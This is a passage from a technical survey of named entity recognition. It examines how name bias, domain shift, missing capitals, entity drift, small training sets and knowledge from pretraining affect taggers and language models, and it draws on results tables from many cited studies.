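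In *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Mishra, He and Belli (2020) offer a more direct way to separate the effect of a name from the effect of its rarity. They put 123 first names from eight groups into the same sentences and added an artificial baseline, either the made-up name *Syedtiastephen* or the model's symbol for an unknown word. The table shows the share of names that each tagger recognised as persons in one set of templates. The first three columns are BiLSTM-CRFs with different word vectors.

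| Names | ConceptNet | GloVe | ELMo | spaCy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 96% | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| White men | 96% | 97% | 91% | 93% |
| Black women | 70% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Hispanic men | 88% | 79% | 86% | 82% |
| Muslim women | 85% | 91% | 81% | 83% |
| Artificial baseline | 47% | 76% | 93% | 30% |

The baseline, an invented name, scores below every group's average with ConceptNet, GloVe and spaCy, so unfamiliarity clearly hurts performance. But it scores above every group's average with ELMo, which builds its vectors from letters. Real names that do worse than an invented one must contain evidence for another type. The three lowest-scoring names with ELMo were *Jana*, *Santiago* and *Salma*, and the tagger most often tagged the first two as locations. Each group has only 15 or 16 names, so one such name can lower its average by as much as six points.

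Commercial software shows similar differences. *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) tested three systems that remove personal information from customer-service text. Error rates were highest for names associated with Black people and with Asian or Pacific Islander people. An open-source system based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, had smaller differences between groups than the commercial ones.

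The best way to separate the causes is to vary popularity independently of the group. *In the Name of Fairness* (2023) does this by testing nine systems that remove names from medical records on 16 sets of names, which differ in gender, race, popularity and decade of popularity. Pham and colleagues compared how well language models recognised each of their rare names with the number of web pages that mention it. Among names resembling those of organisations or bacteria, the more common ones were generally easier to recognise. Among names resembling those of minerals, most models' recognition improved only slightly up to about the middle of the range of web page counts, then declined. A fairly common name can therefore still mislead a model if its form strongly suggests something other than a person.

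## New domains and small training sets

The name-replacement tests change only the names. When a developer runs a news tagger on tweets or medical articles, the sentences, the spelling and often the annotation rules change as well. Each change disables different features, so a low score on new text does not by itself mean that unfamiliar names caused the errors.

### What changes with the domain

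A tagger trained on news from the 1990s has learned to tag *Yeltsin* as a person, but later news mentions *Putin* instead. Word identity and old gazetteers stop helping. Capitalisation and context still work, because reporters write about both presidents in much the same way.

*USFD* (2015) describes a tagger trained on tweets, for which two of the strongest clues to a name are the word *at* just before it and *tonight* just after it. A tagger trained on news is more likely to rely on verbs such as *said* and titles such as *Mr.*, so its contextual features may be of little use on tweets, even when the name was in its training data.

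In text without capitals, *leeds* has a different shape from *Leeds*, and many systems treat it as a different word. Features based on word shape, word identity and case-sensitive lists then all fail at once, even though the rest of the sentence is the same.

A change in annotation rules can break any feature, because the correct labels change while the features of the text stay the same. The training tweets for the *USFD* tagger contain 327 words that begin with a hashtag. Many are names, such as *#BROOKLYN*, but the annotators labelled only five as names, so the tagger learned to treat a hashtag as strong evidence against a name. On a corpus whose annotators do label hashtags, the weight it learned would cause errors, even if the tweets were identical.

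### A newswire model on other text

Augenstein and colleagues trained their three systems on OntoNotes newswire, their largest training set with 33,676 names, and tested them on the other 18 test sets without adaptation. Stanford NER's average F1 was 41.5, compared with 58.0 on the same 18 sets when it was trained on text from the same source as each test set.

Averaged over the three systems, out-of-domain F1 was 56.1 on seen names and 47.7 on unseen ones. Both exceed the overall score partly because they exclude false alarms on ordinary words. The article reports in-domain scores of 76.7 and 53.8, so both scores fall out of domain and the gap between seen and unseen names shrinks from 23 points to 8.

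However, the fall on unseen names is doubtful. The article's own table averages to 79.6 and 50.7 in-domain, and it includes the copying error in SENNA's scores. The error does not affect the two CRF systems, and both scored higher on unseen names out of domain. On the 18 shared test sets, Stanford NER's F1 rose from 47.3 to 50.6 and CRFSuite's from 44.4 to 45.2. SENNA's fell from 52.6 to 46.4 on the 12 test sets without the error. On seen names, Stanford NER's F1 fell from 83.1 to 54.4.

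Its results on six of the test sets help explain the pattern. Each pair gives F1 in-domain and then out of domain:

| Test set | Names in its own training set | Seen names | Unseen names |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMBC tweets | 321 | 70.0 → 38.7 | 21.1 → 46.3 |
| MUC-7 Test | 552 | 95.1 → 63.3 | 46.5 → 70.8 |
| ACE weblogs | 954 | 86.1 → 54.4 | 21.1 → 43.5 |
| MSM 2013 tweets | 2,815 | 84.4 → 31.8 | 66.9 → 56.5 |
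| OntoNotes broadcast news | 8,316 | 95.6 → 61.0 | 75.5 → 35.3 |
| CoNLL Test B | 20,061 | 95.1 → 54.3 | 82.7 → 62.5 |

A model recognises seen names well in-domain because it has stored their usual labels and the test set uses the names in the same way. In a different corpus, the same string may have another type or follow another annotation rule, and the stored label then causes errors. For unseen names, the model relies on endings, shapes and contexts, which it learns better from 33,676 names than from a few hundred. The extra data more than made up for the poorer match when the original training set was tiny, but recognition of unseen names also got worse when that set was large.

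The seen and unseen groups also change between the two tests, since "unseen" now means absent from OntoNotes newswire. Some of the published figures cannot be right. For the ACE telephone conversations, Stanford NER's reported recall is 42% on seen names and 54% on unseen ones but only 22% overall, and the overall figure must lie between the other two.

On five test sets, the three systems did better on average with unseen names than with seen ones. The difference was large for MSM (52.2 for unseen names against 33.6 for seen) and CoNLL Test A (67.3 against 56.9), moderate for CoNLL Test B, and under a point for the Ritter and UMBC tweets. Augenstein and colleagues suggest that out-of-domain testing encourages generalisation and that CoNLL-2003 has very regular contexts, such as those in cricket reports. Out-of-domain testing explains little of the difference, because the same trained model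 labels both seen and unseen names. They treat MSM as an outlier because its test set is small and noisy, but with 1,432 names it is larger than eleven of the others.

The kinds of names in each group are a more likely cause. A place name that appears in both OntoNotes and CoNLL-2003 often refers to a sports team in CoNLL-2003's Reuters stories, so the label the model has memorised is wrong there. Many of the unseen names are personal names, which tend to have a regular form. Nobody has tested this explanation on these corpora.

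Stanford NER's score on CoNLL-2003 Test B falls from 87.1 to 53.5 when it is trained on OntoNotes newswire instead of the CoNLL-2003 training data. Augenstein and colleagues attribute part of the fall on CoNLL-2003 to differences in the names, since the two corpora come from different years. Their memorisation baseline casts doubt on this explanation for Test B, because a lookup table built from OntoNotes newswire scores 32.1, almost the same as the 32.3 of one built from the CoNLL-2003 training data. Contexts, spelling and annotation rules must account for most of Stanford NER's loss.

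They also recommend the baseline as a quick way to choose a training corpus. If lookup works better with the foreign corpus than with the in-domain one, they say, a trained system will too. In their tables, this holds in only six of nine cases for Stanford NER. On OntoNotes broadcast news, lookup improved from 23.6 to 30.6 while Stanford NER fell from 85.8 to 47.9. Annotating a few thousand sentences from the new domain may be safer. Augenstein and colleagues cite work from 2009 in which a tagger trained on 24,000 words of annotated tweets beat attempts to adapt one from CoNLL-2003.

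### When the capitals disappear

The worst out-of-domain result came from ACE broadcast news, where both CRF systems scored an F1 of 0 after training on OntoNotes newswire. All the names in the ACE corpus are in lower case, whereas names in the newswire begin with capitals. Both systems did better when trained on other ACE broadcast news, which has the same lower-case names. Stanford NER scored 41.6 and CRFSuite scored 31.9. With newswire training, SENNA, which relies mainly on word embeddings, scored 10.4, and the lookup table scored only 0.3 because it treats *Baghdad* and *baghdad* as different strings.

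The newswire models had presumably learned that a word without a capital is almost never a name, and the contextual features in the lower-case sentences were too weak to outweigh that evidence. Similarly, the road edges were too weak a cue to steer Pomerleau's vehicle once the ditch had changed sides.

Neural taggers have the same weakness. Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019), in *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, trained a BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo vectors on CoNLL-2003. Its F1 was 92.5 on the ordinary test set and 34.5 on a lower-case copy. They then changed only the capitalisation of the training or test data. The last column gives F1 for finding names of any type in the Broad Twitter Corpus, again after training on CoNLL-2003.

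| Capitals in the data | CoNLL test, original | CoNLL test, lower case | Tweets, finding names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.5 | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Removed from training and test data | 89.3 | 89.3 | 53.1 |
| Training on the original plus a lower-case copy | 91.7 | 89.3 | 66.1 |
| Removed from half the training sentences | 91.7 | 89.1 | 64.7 |
| Restored by software in test data only | 82.9 | 82.9 | 58.2 |
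| Restored by software in training and test data | 90.3 | 90.3 | 62.7 |

A model trained and tested without capitals still scores 89.3, so in this corpus capitals add only about three points beyond what other features provide. The ordinary model loses 58 points without them because it has learned to depend on them. These scores combine seen and unseen names, though, and capitals may help more with unseen names, which a model cannot have memorised.

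Training on both versions is a form of feature dropout for capitals. It lowers the score by less than a point on normal text and raises it by 7.5 points on tweets. Capitals are unreliable in tweets, but removing them altogether lowers the Twitter score, probably because they still carry some information. Restoring capitals in the test data alone works badly because CoNLL-2003 has unusual capitalisation, for example in headlines and sports tables. The restoring software scored 93 on Wikipedia text but only 77 on the CoNLL test set.

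Mayhew, Gupta and Roth later gave a tagger the truecasing software's predictions about capitals as additional input, leaving the text unchanged (*Robust Named Entity Recognition with Truecasing Pretraining*, 2019). This improved results on lower-case text and achieved the best score on WNUT 2017 at the time.

### Entity drift

Entity drift is a change over time in the names used for an entity type. Augenstein and colleagues note that the locations named in English newswire are often *Iraq* and *Kuwait* in 1991, and *Atlanta*, *Bosnia* and *Kabul* in 1996. A model that learned the type largely from particular names will do worse when the names change, even though the type stays the same.

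Drift was measured by counting the mentions in one corpus whose surface form also occurs as a name in another. In these tables, the mentions come from the corpus in the row and are checked against known names from the source in the column. The dates are from the article.

| News | From MUC-7 (1996) | From CoNLL-2003 training (1996–97) | From ACE newswire (2000–03) | From OntoNotes newswire (2007–14) |
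|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUC-7 | – | 33.0% | 14.8% | 50.5% |
| CoNLL-2003 | 6.8% | – | 18.6% | 35.4% |
| ACE | 9.1% | 48.7% | – | 57.3% |
| OntoNotes | 5.7% | 20.1% | 10.4% | – |

| Twitter | From Ritter (2010) | From UMBC (2011) | From MSM training (2013) | From WNUT 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ritter | – | 5.0% | 16.2% | 5.3% |
| UMBC | 9.3% | – | 12.1% | 3.2% |
| MSM | 14.3% | 6.1% | – | 2.6% |
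| WNUT 2015 | 11.1% | 3.0% | 10.4% | – |

On average, a news corpus covers 26% of the names in another news corpus, while a Twitter corpus covers 8% of the names in another Twitter corpus. Corpus size explains much of this difference, although Augenstein and colleagues conclude that names drift less in news. CoNLL-2003 covers a third of the names in MUC-7, but MUC-7, which is from the same period, covers only 7% of those in CoNLL-2003 because it is far smaller. OntoNotes covers half of the names in MUC-7 despite the years between them. When corpora are closer in size, the advantage of news nearly disappears. ACE newswire, with 3,835 names, covers an average of 15% of the names in the other news corpora, and the MSM training set, with 2,815, covers an average of 13% of those in the other Twitter corpora. The tables are good evidence that any corpus misses most of another corpus's names unless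 it is very large, but they are weak evidence about how fast names drift.

The developers of the *USFD* tagger tried to compensate for drift. Most of their training tweets were from 2010, but they expected the test tweets to be from 2015. They added 420 tweets from 2015 and multiplied the feature values of the older ones by 0.7 to give them less weight. They report that this reduced the harm from drift, but they give no scores with and without the change. They also note that the size of an effect is hard to measure with so little data. The finished tagger scored 42.5, or 59.8 when entity types were ignored, so much of the difficulty was in choosing the type.

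### Reuters news, 24 years later

The effect of time is easier to isolate when the publisher and the annotation rules stay the same. Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, collected Reuters articles from 5 to 7 December 2020 to match the original CoNLL-2003 test set, which comes almost entirely from the same days in 1996. They annotated about the same number of words by the original rules. As a check, they also relabelled the original test set, and their labels agreed with the published ones at an F1 of 95.5. They trained more than 20 models on the original training data and compared their scores on the two test sets.

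| Model | Change in F1, 1996 to 2020 |
|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF with GloVe vectors | −20.3% |
| Stanford NER | −13.3% |
| BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo vectors | −5.7% |
| Flair | −5.6% |
| BERT-large | −2.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | +0.6% |
| T5 with 3 billion parameters | +0.7% |

The best models lost no performance over 24 years, so old annotations can stay useful for a long time. Implementation matters as well as design, since another GloVe-based BiLSTM-CRF lost only 6.5%.

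Liu and Ritter considered whether older models had simply adapted to a test set that researchers had reused for two decades. Each extra point on that 1996 test went with about 2.7 points on the new one, whereas adaptation should have made improvements carry over only partly. Most models also did slightly better when Liu and Ritter divided the original corpus into new training and test sets.

They attribute the losses mainly to the age of the text used for pretraining. When they retrained ELMo on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of 2007 to 2011, its F1 on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8, with almost no change on the 1996 articles. For Flair, newer pretraining text narrowed the gap between the two tests by 2.7 points, but more than half of that came from a lower score on the 1996 articles. They also continued pretraining RoBERTa on news from a single year at a time, from 2007 to 2019.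 Later years tended to give better results on the 2020 articles relative to the 1996 ones, with a correlation of 0.55.

These experiments do not show which features had gone out of date. Newer text contains both newer names and newer ways of writing about them, and Liu and Ritter do not score seen and unseen names separately. They cite a 2022 study by Agarwal and Nenkova that also found no decline with RoBERTa vectors on tweets from 2014 to 2019.

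*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that current language models still make more errors predicting text as the gap between the pretraining year and the test year grows, and that error grows more when the test text is the newer of the two. The paper measures text prediction, not entity recognition, and a tagger with good contextual features could be less sensitive to the gap. Historical documents pose the reverse problem, because their names may no longer appear in modern text. *A Study of Temporal Fusion Strategies for Named Entity Recognition* (2026) adds that scanning errors also distort the spelling in old documents, so names and spelling conventions change together.

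### Training sets of equal size

A new domain usually has little annotated text, and the low scores that result can be mistaken for a sign that the domain itself is difficult. To separate the two effects, Augenstein and colleagues cut every training set to 321 names, the number in the smallest set, UMBC. They kept sentences from the beginning of each corpus until they reached that number. The table shows Stanford NER's F1 before and after the cut.

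| Test set | Names in full training set | F1, full | F1, cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes newswire | 33,676 | 82.8 | 41.3 |
| CoNLL Test B | 20,061 | 87.1 | 54.6 |
| OntoNotes broadcast news | 8,316 | 85.8 | 65.9 |
| MSM 2013 tweets | 2,815 | 70.3 | 51.3 |
| ACE weblogs | 954 | 32.3 | 32.7 |
| Ritter tweets | 816 | 48.6 | 42.7 |
| UMBC tweets | 321 | 23.9 | 23.9 |

When the training sets are cut to equal size, CoNLL Test B's lead over the MSM tweets shrinks from 17 points to 3, and OntoNotes newswire falls below two of the three Twitter corpora. Much of the apparent difficulty of tweets therefore comes from a shortage of annotated tweets. Averaged over the three systems, however, F1 is still higher for newswire (52.5) than for Twitter (40.5) or web text (37.5). The published article concludes that web and social media text "yield similar F1" to newswire at equal size. In an earlier preprint,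 Augenstein and colleagues say that both still score lower, which fits the averages better.

Cutting each training corpus to its opening sentences is a rough method, because the opening of a news corpus may cover only a few stories, and a corpus with few names per sentence is left with more text than one with many. Across all 19 test sets, the cut lowered Stanford NER's recall from 53.5% to 35.4%, but its precision only from 70.6% to 63.0%. The main effect of having less training data was that the tagger left more names unlabelled.

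SENNA's F1 fell the least, by about 12 points on average, compared with 15 for Stanford NER and 16 for CRFSuite, probably because its embeddings come from unannotated text. Similarly, Liu and Ritter found that a RoBERTa model trained on only a tenth of the CoNLL-2003 data did at least as well on the 2020 articles as on the old test set. Flair needed more annotated data to narrow the gap between its scores on the two.

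### Why small samples breed misleading features

A small sample also makes unreliable features look reliable. Suppose a feature goes with persons 60% of the time and with locations otherwise. It is weak evidence, and the weight that reflects it correctly is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, toward person. If it occurs five times in the training data, the probability that all five are persons is

$$0.6^5 \approx 0.078$$

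and the probability that all five are locations is 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.010. Among 1,000 such features, about 78 therefore look like perfect evidence for a person and 10 like perfect evidence for a location. Many others lean the wrong way without looking perfect:

| Occurrences in training | Always with persons | Always with locations | More often with locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 400 |
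| 3 | 216 | 64 | 352 |
| 5 | 78 | 10 | 317 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 267 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 154 |

The values in the last column fall slowly. Even after 25 occurrences, about 15% of the features still point to the wrong type on balance. With more data, features stop looking falsely certain long before they all stop favouring the wrong type.

The penalty on large weights helps, but only up to a point. If a feature occurs *n* times, always with persons, and the model has no other evidence, training stops where the gap between the observed and expected counts equals the pull of the penalty:

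$$n\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}\right) = \mu w$$

With *n* = 5 and μ = 1, the weight is about 1.18. The model then gives "person" a probability of 0.76 when the true probability is 0.60. For each of the ten features that happened to occur only with locations, it gives "location" 0.76 when the true probability is 0.40. A larger μ would reduce both errors but would also shrink weights that should be large.

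A model has no learned weight for an unseen name such as *Torvik* that could offset misleading features, so a few weights learned from chance patterns may decide its label. In practice, features also overlap. The same five training sentences may supply a neighbouring word, its ending and its shape as separate features, so one coincidence can produce several misleading features. A pretrained network starts with better representations than separate yes-or-no features, but with five examples of a type, it has no more labels than a feature-based model for telling a real pattern from a chance one.

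### Five examples of each type

*Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario* (2022) tested the effect of adding annotated sentences to a model's input. Its training sets for CoNLL-2003 had five examples of each entity type, in about eight sentences. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on these sets and attached one labelled example of each type to every input, during both training and testing. They repeated each experiment with five sampled training sets and three random starting points.

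| Text attached to the input | F1 on CoNLL-2003 |
|---|---|
| None | 28.7 |
| Labelled examples | 46.3 |
| The same examples with wrong labels | 46.2 |
| Random words from the training sentences | 46.0 |
| Random words from the whole vocabulary | 41.3 |

Attaching examples improves performance substantially, almost entirely by raising recall from 23% to 45%. But wrong labels and random words work almost as well, so the model can hardly be learning what a person or a place is from the examples. The gain is much smaller on OntoNotes (37.4 to 40.2) and with RoBERTa on CoNLL-2003 (52.1 to 54.0), and it disappears with 20 examples of each type.

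The researchers then tested the models on NRB, where the name suggests the wrong type, and on its control set WTS, where the name suggests the right one. With five examples of each type, the attached examples raised F1 from 27.0 to 68.1 on WTS, but only from 15.8 to 29.4 on NRB. With 20 examples of each type, the attached examples still added 13 points on WTS but lowered the score on NRB.

The attached examples led the model to label many words as persons that it had previously left unlabelled. On WTS, 95% of those changes were correct, but on NRB only 29% were. In "A post office operated at Clinton from 1856 to 1859", for example, the model now labelled *Clinton* as a person. It had become more likely to label names, and it gave them the type that the name suggested. Names in an ordinary test set usually suggest the right type, so there the change looks like better learning from few examples.

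### Biomedical names

Annotated biomedical corpora are small, and new names appear constantly. Kim and Kang point out that companies replace drugs' research codes with marketing names, as when *CGP-57148B* became *Gleevec*. Spelling features usually carry over to unseen names, but a model that has learned to recognise drugs by their digits and hyphens can't use those features to recognise the new name. Kim and Kang report that a debiasing method improved generalisation.

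Biomedical corpora also differ in what they annotate. Galea, Laponogov and Veselkov (2018), in *Exploiting and assessing multi-source data for supervised biomedical named entity recognition*, gathered published corpora for genes, proteins, drugs and similar types, and tested models on corpora not used in their training. Models trained on a single corpus lost much of their accuracy. A tagger's score on one corpus is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform across the millions of articles that researchers want to search.

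One response is to train on several corpora together, since a quirk of one corpus is less likely to hold in all of them. *HunFlair* did this with 23 corpora converted to a common format. On corpora outside its training data, its tagger beat the next best ready-made tool by an average of 7.3 points. When trained and tested on the same corpus, it only matched the best research systems. Its language model was also trained on about 24 million biomedical abstracts and 3 million full articles, so the gain does not come from the mixture of corpora alone.

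Some ambiguous biomedical names cause no problem for NER. *HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition* gives the example of *RSV*, which can mean Rous sarcoma virus or respiratory syncytial virus. Only the context determines which virus an article is about, but a tagger that labels *RSV* as a virus is right either way.

Annotated text from the domain is still worth having in 2026, as the ten-point gap on *PrionNER* between trained and zero-shot models shows.

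## Names a language model already knows from pretraining

A drug name can be missing from every annotated corpus and still appear on thousands of web pages. A language model pretrained on those pages may already have learned that the name refers to a drug, even though it counts as an unseen entity. A CRF trained only on annotated text has no such second source, so for a CRF, unlike a large language model, a name absent from the annotated data is effectively unknown.

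### Four combinations

| | In the annotated training data | Not in the annotated training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar from pretraining** | *London*, in a news corpus | a well-known footballer whom no training sentence mentions |
| **Not familiar from pretraining** | an employee's name in a company's annotated emails | *Tavrin*, an invented village |

The usual split by annotated data counts both the footballer and *Tavrin* as unseen. A model can label the footballer from what it learned in pretraining, but it can label *Tavrin* only from the form of the name and the context. Recall on "unseen" names therefore combines two abilities, in proportions that vary between models because each was pretrained on different text.

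Language models also know some names better than others. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 language models an open question about each of 4,685 people, tools and other entities. A model counted as recognising an entity only if it gave a specific, correct fact that the question did not reveal. On average, 92% of the models recognised a named machine-learning method and 40% recognised a working researcher, but only 9% recognised a person listed as an author of GPT-5's system card. Evidently, a name can appear in a well-known public document and models may still recall almost nothing about the person. NER requires less knowledge than this test, though, because a model only has to know that the name belongs to a person.

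### How to test names that are new in both senses

Invented names are the simplest choice. Li and Shi included fictional people and tools as a check, and the models recognised them at most 2% of the time. In an NER test, a researcher could replace a known town with an invented one that has the same ending and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. The fall in recall would measure how much the model's knowledge of that town had helped. Adding half of the known names and half of the invented names to the annotated training data would fill all four cells of the table.

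Asking a model whether it knows a name is less reliable. Li and Shi found that the answers reflect how well known such an entity is likely to be rather than what the model can recall about it. Names coined after a model's training ended are more natural than invented ones, but they stop being unseen once newer models are trained on text that contains them, as has happened with the names in WNUT 2017.

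A more radical method is to change the pretraining. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on text in which a tagger had replaced names with placeholders for their types. Comparing such a model with an ordinary one on the same sentences would show the effect of stored knowledge. However, the tagger missed 10 to 13% of mentions, and these tended to be the rare names that a test of unfamiliar names would use. The placeholders also give the type in every context, so the model may learn more from context than an ordinary one.

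### Eight open models, prompted and fine-tuned

Zhan and colleagues asked whether language models recognise names or recall labels memorised in pretraining. They tested eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Qwen, Granite and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each one with LoRA, which trains added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives the models' F1 scores when they repeated the sentence with the names marked. GENIA is a corpus of biomedical abstracts. Like ACE 2005, it contains names inside other names.

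| System | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes | ACE 2005 | GENIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT tagger | 91.7 | 89.2 | – | – |
| Best specialised model on each corpus | 93.6 | 92.1 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| Eight language models, average | 93.6 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.0 |
| Best of the eight on each corpus | 93.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 79.7 |

The output format mattered more than the choice of model. When the models had to list names with their character positions, average F1 on CoNLL-2003 fell to 61.6. Ignoring the positions brought it back to 92.4, so the models had found the names but miscounted the characters.

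Zhan and colleagues blame the low GENIA scores on a lack of biomedical knowledge. That is plausible, but GENIA's nested names are also more difficult. All the models did worse on nested names than on ordinary ones, and in most formats the drop was larger on GENIA than on ACE 2005.

To test for memorisation, they gave the same models five solved examples instead of fine-tuning them. Scores were far lower than with fine-tuning. They argue that the models would have done well without fine-tuning if they had memorised which label goes with which name. They got the same result on CleanCoNLL, a corrected version of CoNLL-2003. Users have to rebuild CleanCoNLL from scripts, so it is unlikely to have been in the pretraining text. It contains the same news stories and names as CoNLL-2003, however, so it controls only for memorised annotations.

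A low score with five examples may also mean that the model learned the names in pretraining but not the annotation rules. Scores by entity type suggest this. In *DE-NER* (2026), GPT-3.5, by now an old model, labelled CoNLL-2003 from a plain prompt with no training. Its F1 was 91.2 on persons, 72.1 on locations, 58.9 on organisations and 21.2 on miscellaneous names. It is fairly obvious what counts as a person, but the miscellaneous class is defined by a list of conventions. Questioning the model in a dialogue raised its score on that class to 49.6 without any solved examples, so the model already had some of the ability.

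Chaganti's results for GLiNER-large without fine-tuning fit the same explanation. The model's F1 on persons was 89.3 on CoNLL-2003 and 71.4 on the harder WNUT 2017, but its F1 on locations was about 66 on both. CoNLL-2003's practice of labelling cities as sports teams could explain the low score on famous places.

Five examples are also very few. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) put up to 500 into the prompt, again without changing any weights. F1 for Llama 3.1 70B on four datasets was:

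| Examples in the prompt | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 31.0 |
| 5 | 50.9 | 58.7 | 67.1 | 33.5 |
| 500 | 68.5 | 74.8 | 89.7 | 52.1 |

Some of the gain may come from names that appear in both the examples and the test text. Even so, a model's score with five examples is a poor measure of what it learned in pretraining.

### Letters in place of type names

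In their second test, Zhan and colleagues replaced the type labels with arbitrary letters and fine-tuned the models again. In "Havel praises Czech native Albright as friend", *Havel* and *Albright* were labelled B and *Czech* was labelled D. In one version the instructions explained each letter, and in the other the models had to learn the meanings from the training examples.

| Average change in F1 | Letters explained | Letters not explained |
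|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | −0.17 | +0.01 |
| CleanCoNLL | −0.04 | +0.02 |

They conclude from this and the five-example test that the models do not rely on memorised pairs of names and labels, but that does not follow. The CoNLL-2003 training set has about 14,000 sentences, which is plenty for learning that B means a person. A model that has learned in pretraining that *Havel* was a Czech president can then write B as easily as PER. An ordinary BERT tagger's labels are only numbered outputs, and nobody takes that as proof that it ignores what it learned about names. The experiment does show that fine-tuned models don't need the labels to be meaningful words.

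Another experiment by Zhan and colleagues suggests that stored knowledge survives fine-tuning. After NER training, LLaMA3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell only from 68.8 to 67.1, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 73.4 to 72.8. On DROP, a reading test whose answers are often names, the two models gained 26 and 45 points. A test of memorised names would have to change the names themselves, which Zhan and colleagues never do.

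### Fewer missed names, about as many wrong types

Zhan and colleagues compared LLaMA3.1-8B with BERT-MRC, a specialised model that treats NER as answering questions about a text. LLaMA found the name in "Italy recalled Marcello Cuttitta" and BERT-MRC missed it, which they attribute to LLaMA's wider knowledge of the world. The overall pattern of errors is more informative than this example, which is weak evidence because *Marcello* is a common Italian first name and the verb suggests a person.

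The published figures are shares of each model's errors, not error rates. The two F1 scores, 93.0 for BERT-MRC and 93.9 for LLaMA, allow a rough conversion, on the assumption that each boundary error spoils exactly one annotated name:

| Error | Share of errors, BERT-MRC | Share of errors, LLaMA | Per 100 names, BERT-MRC | Per 100 names, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name missed | 45.5% | 13.7% | 4.3 | 1.1 |
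| Wrong type | 29.0% | 38.2% | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Label where there is no name | 11.1% | 25.2% | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Wrong boundaries | 14.4% | 22.9% | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Wrong types make up a larger share of LLaMA's errors mainly because it misses so few names. The estimated number of wrong types is almost the same for both models. Pretraining on more text seems to have helped LLaMA find names without making it better at choosing the type the annotators wanted, although the two models also differ in size and design.

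Finding names may not require a large model. In *ToMMeR*, Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on vectors from an early layer of a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, without changing the model itself. The classifier found 93% of all mentions across 13 NER corpora, but it also marked many phrases that the annotators had not, such as *philosopher*. It found only 42% of mentions on ACE 2005, where a mention can be a pronoun or include the word *the*. This result limits the paper's claim that the boundaries of mentions are independent of any annotation scheme.

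### When stored knowledge conflicts with the annotation rules

LLaMA labelled *Permian* as a location in a sentence about "Permian cash prices". The correct label in CoNLL-2003 is miscellaneous, because the rules put adjectives formed from names in that class. BERT-MRC labelled it correctly. Zhan and colleagues explain that LLaMA learned in pretraining to associate the word with a region, and applied that association instead of the rule. The association is accurate, and the label would be reasonable without the rule, since *Chicago* in "Chicago cash prices" would be a location.

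Some of the labels counted as errors may be correct. LLaMA also lost credit for labelling *Super 12*, a sports competition, as a miscellaneous name, although the definition in its instructions includes events. More knowledge about the competition could not have improved its score.

*Financial Named Entity Recognition* (2025) reports a similar case in which a language model labelled *British* as a location because the word relates to the UK. The corpus annotators did not count it as a name. Under the CoNLL-2003 rules it would be labelled miscellaneous, and in OntoNotes it would belong to a class for nationalities. A model cannot work out which of these treatments the user wants from what it has learned about Britain.

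Name regularity bias in BERT has a different source, since the name suggests the wrong type and the context could correct it. Context cannot correct a model that applies the wrong annotation scheme. *UniversalNER* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) handles differences between schemes by putting the corpus's name in the prompt when training on several corpora at once. The model can then learn, for example, that ACE counts *she* as a mention of a person and MultiNERD does not. A user with new documents has no corpus name to supply and has to describe the rules or annotate some examples.

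### Names in a Sanskrit epic

*Padārtha*, a 2026 Sanskrit benchmark built on the *Mahābhārata*, reports recall on seen and unseen entities for both older and newer models. A Sanskrit scholar assigned one of 18 types to each of about 12,600 entries in a 1904 index of the epic's names, and each mention took the label of the entry it was linked to. The scholar also hand-corrected the test set, which contains many rare names.

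The researchers trained or fine-tuned five models. They also prompted three language models to mark the names and then, in a second step, to classify them using five similar training examples. The table gives recall.

| Model | Seen, 5 types | Unseen, 5 types | Seen, 18 types | Unseen, 18 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRF | 71.9 | 8.8 | 63.7 | 4.6 |
| MuRIL, fine-tuned | 80.6 | 24.0 | 72.5 | 18.3 |
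| ByT5, fine-tuned | 81.9 | 22.4 | 71.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 81.8 | 25.1 | 75.2 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B, fine-tuned | 77.0 | 27.2 | 68.4 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 30.4 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B, prompted | 59.3 | 26.5 | 46.5 | 16.1 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, prompted** | **86.3** | **67.2** | **76.4** | **55.6** |

With the five broad types, fine-tuning Gemma on more than 68,000 verses raised its recall by 18 points on seen names but by less than one point on unseen names. The comparison is a little unfair to fine-tuning because the prompted models were instructed to mark anything doubtful, and Gemma's precision was 48% when prompted, compared with 79% after fine-tuning. Still, Gemma seems to have learned mostly about the particular names in the annotated verses.

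Gemini found more than twice as many unseen names as any other model. It also assigned labels more readily, with a precision of 66%, but it had the best overall F1 on the broad types, at 71.1 against 63.8 for the fine-tuned Qwen. The prompt alone can't explain Gemini's lead, because Gemma had the same prompt.

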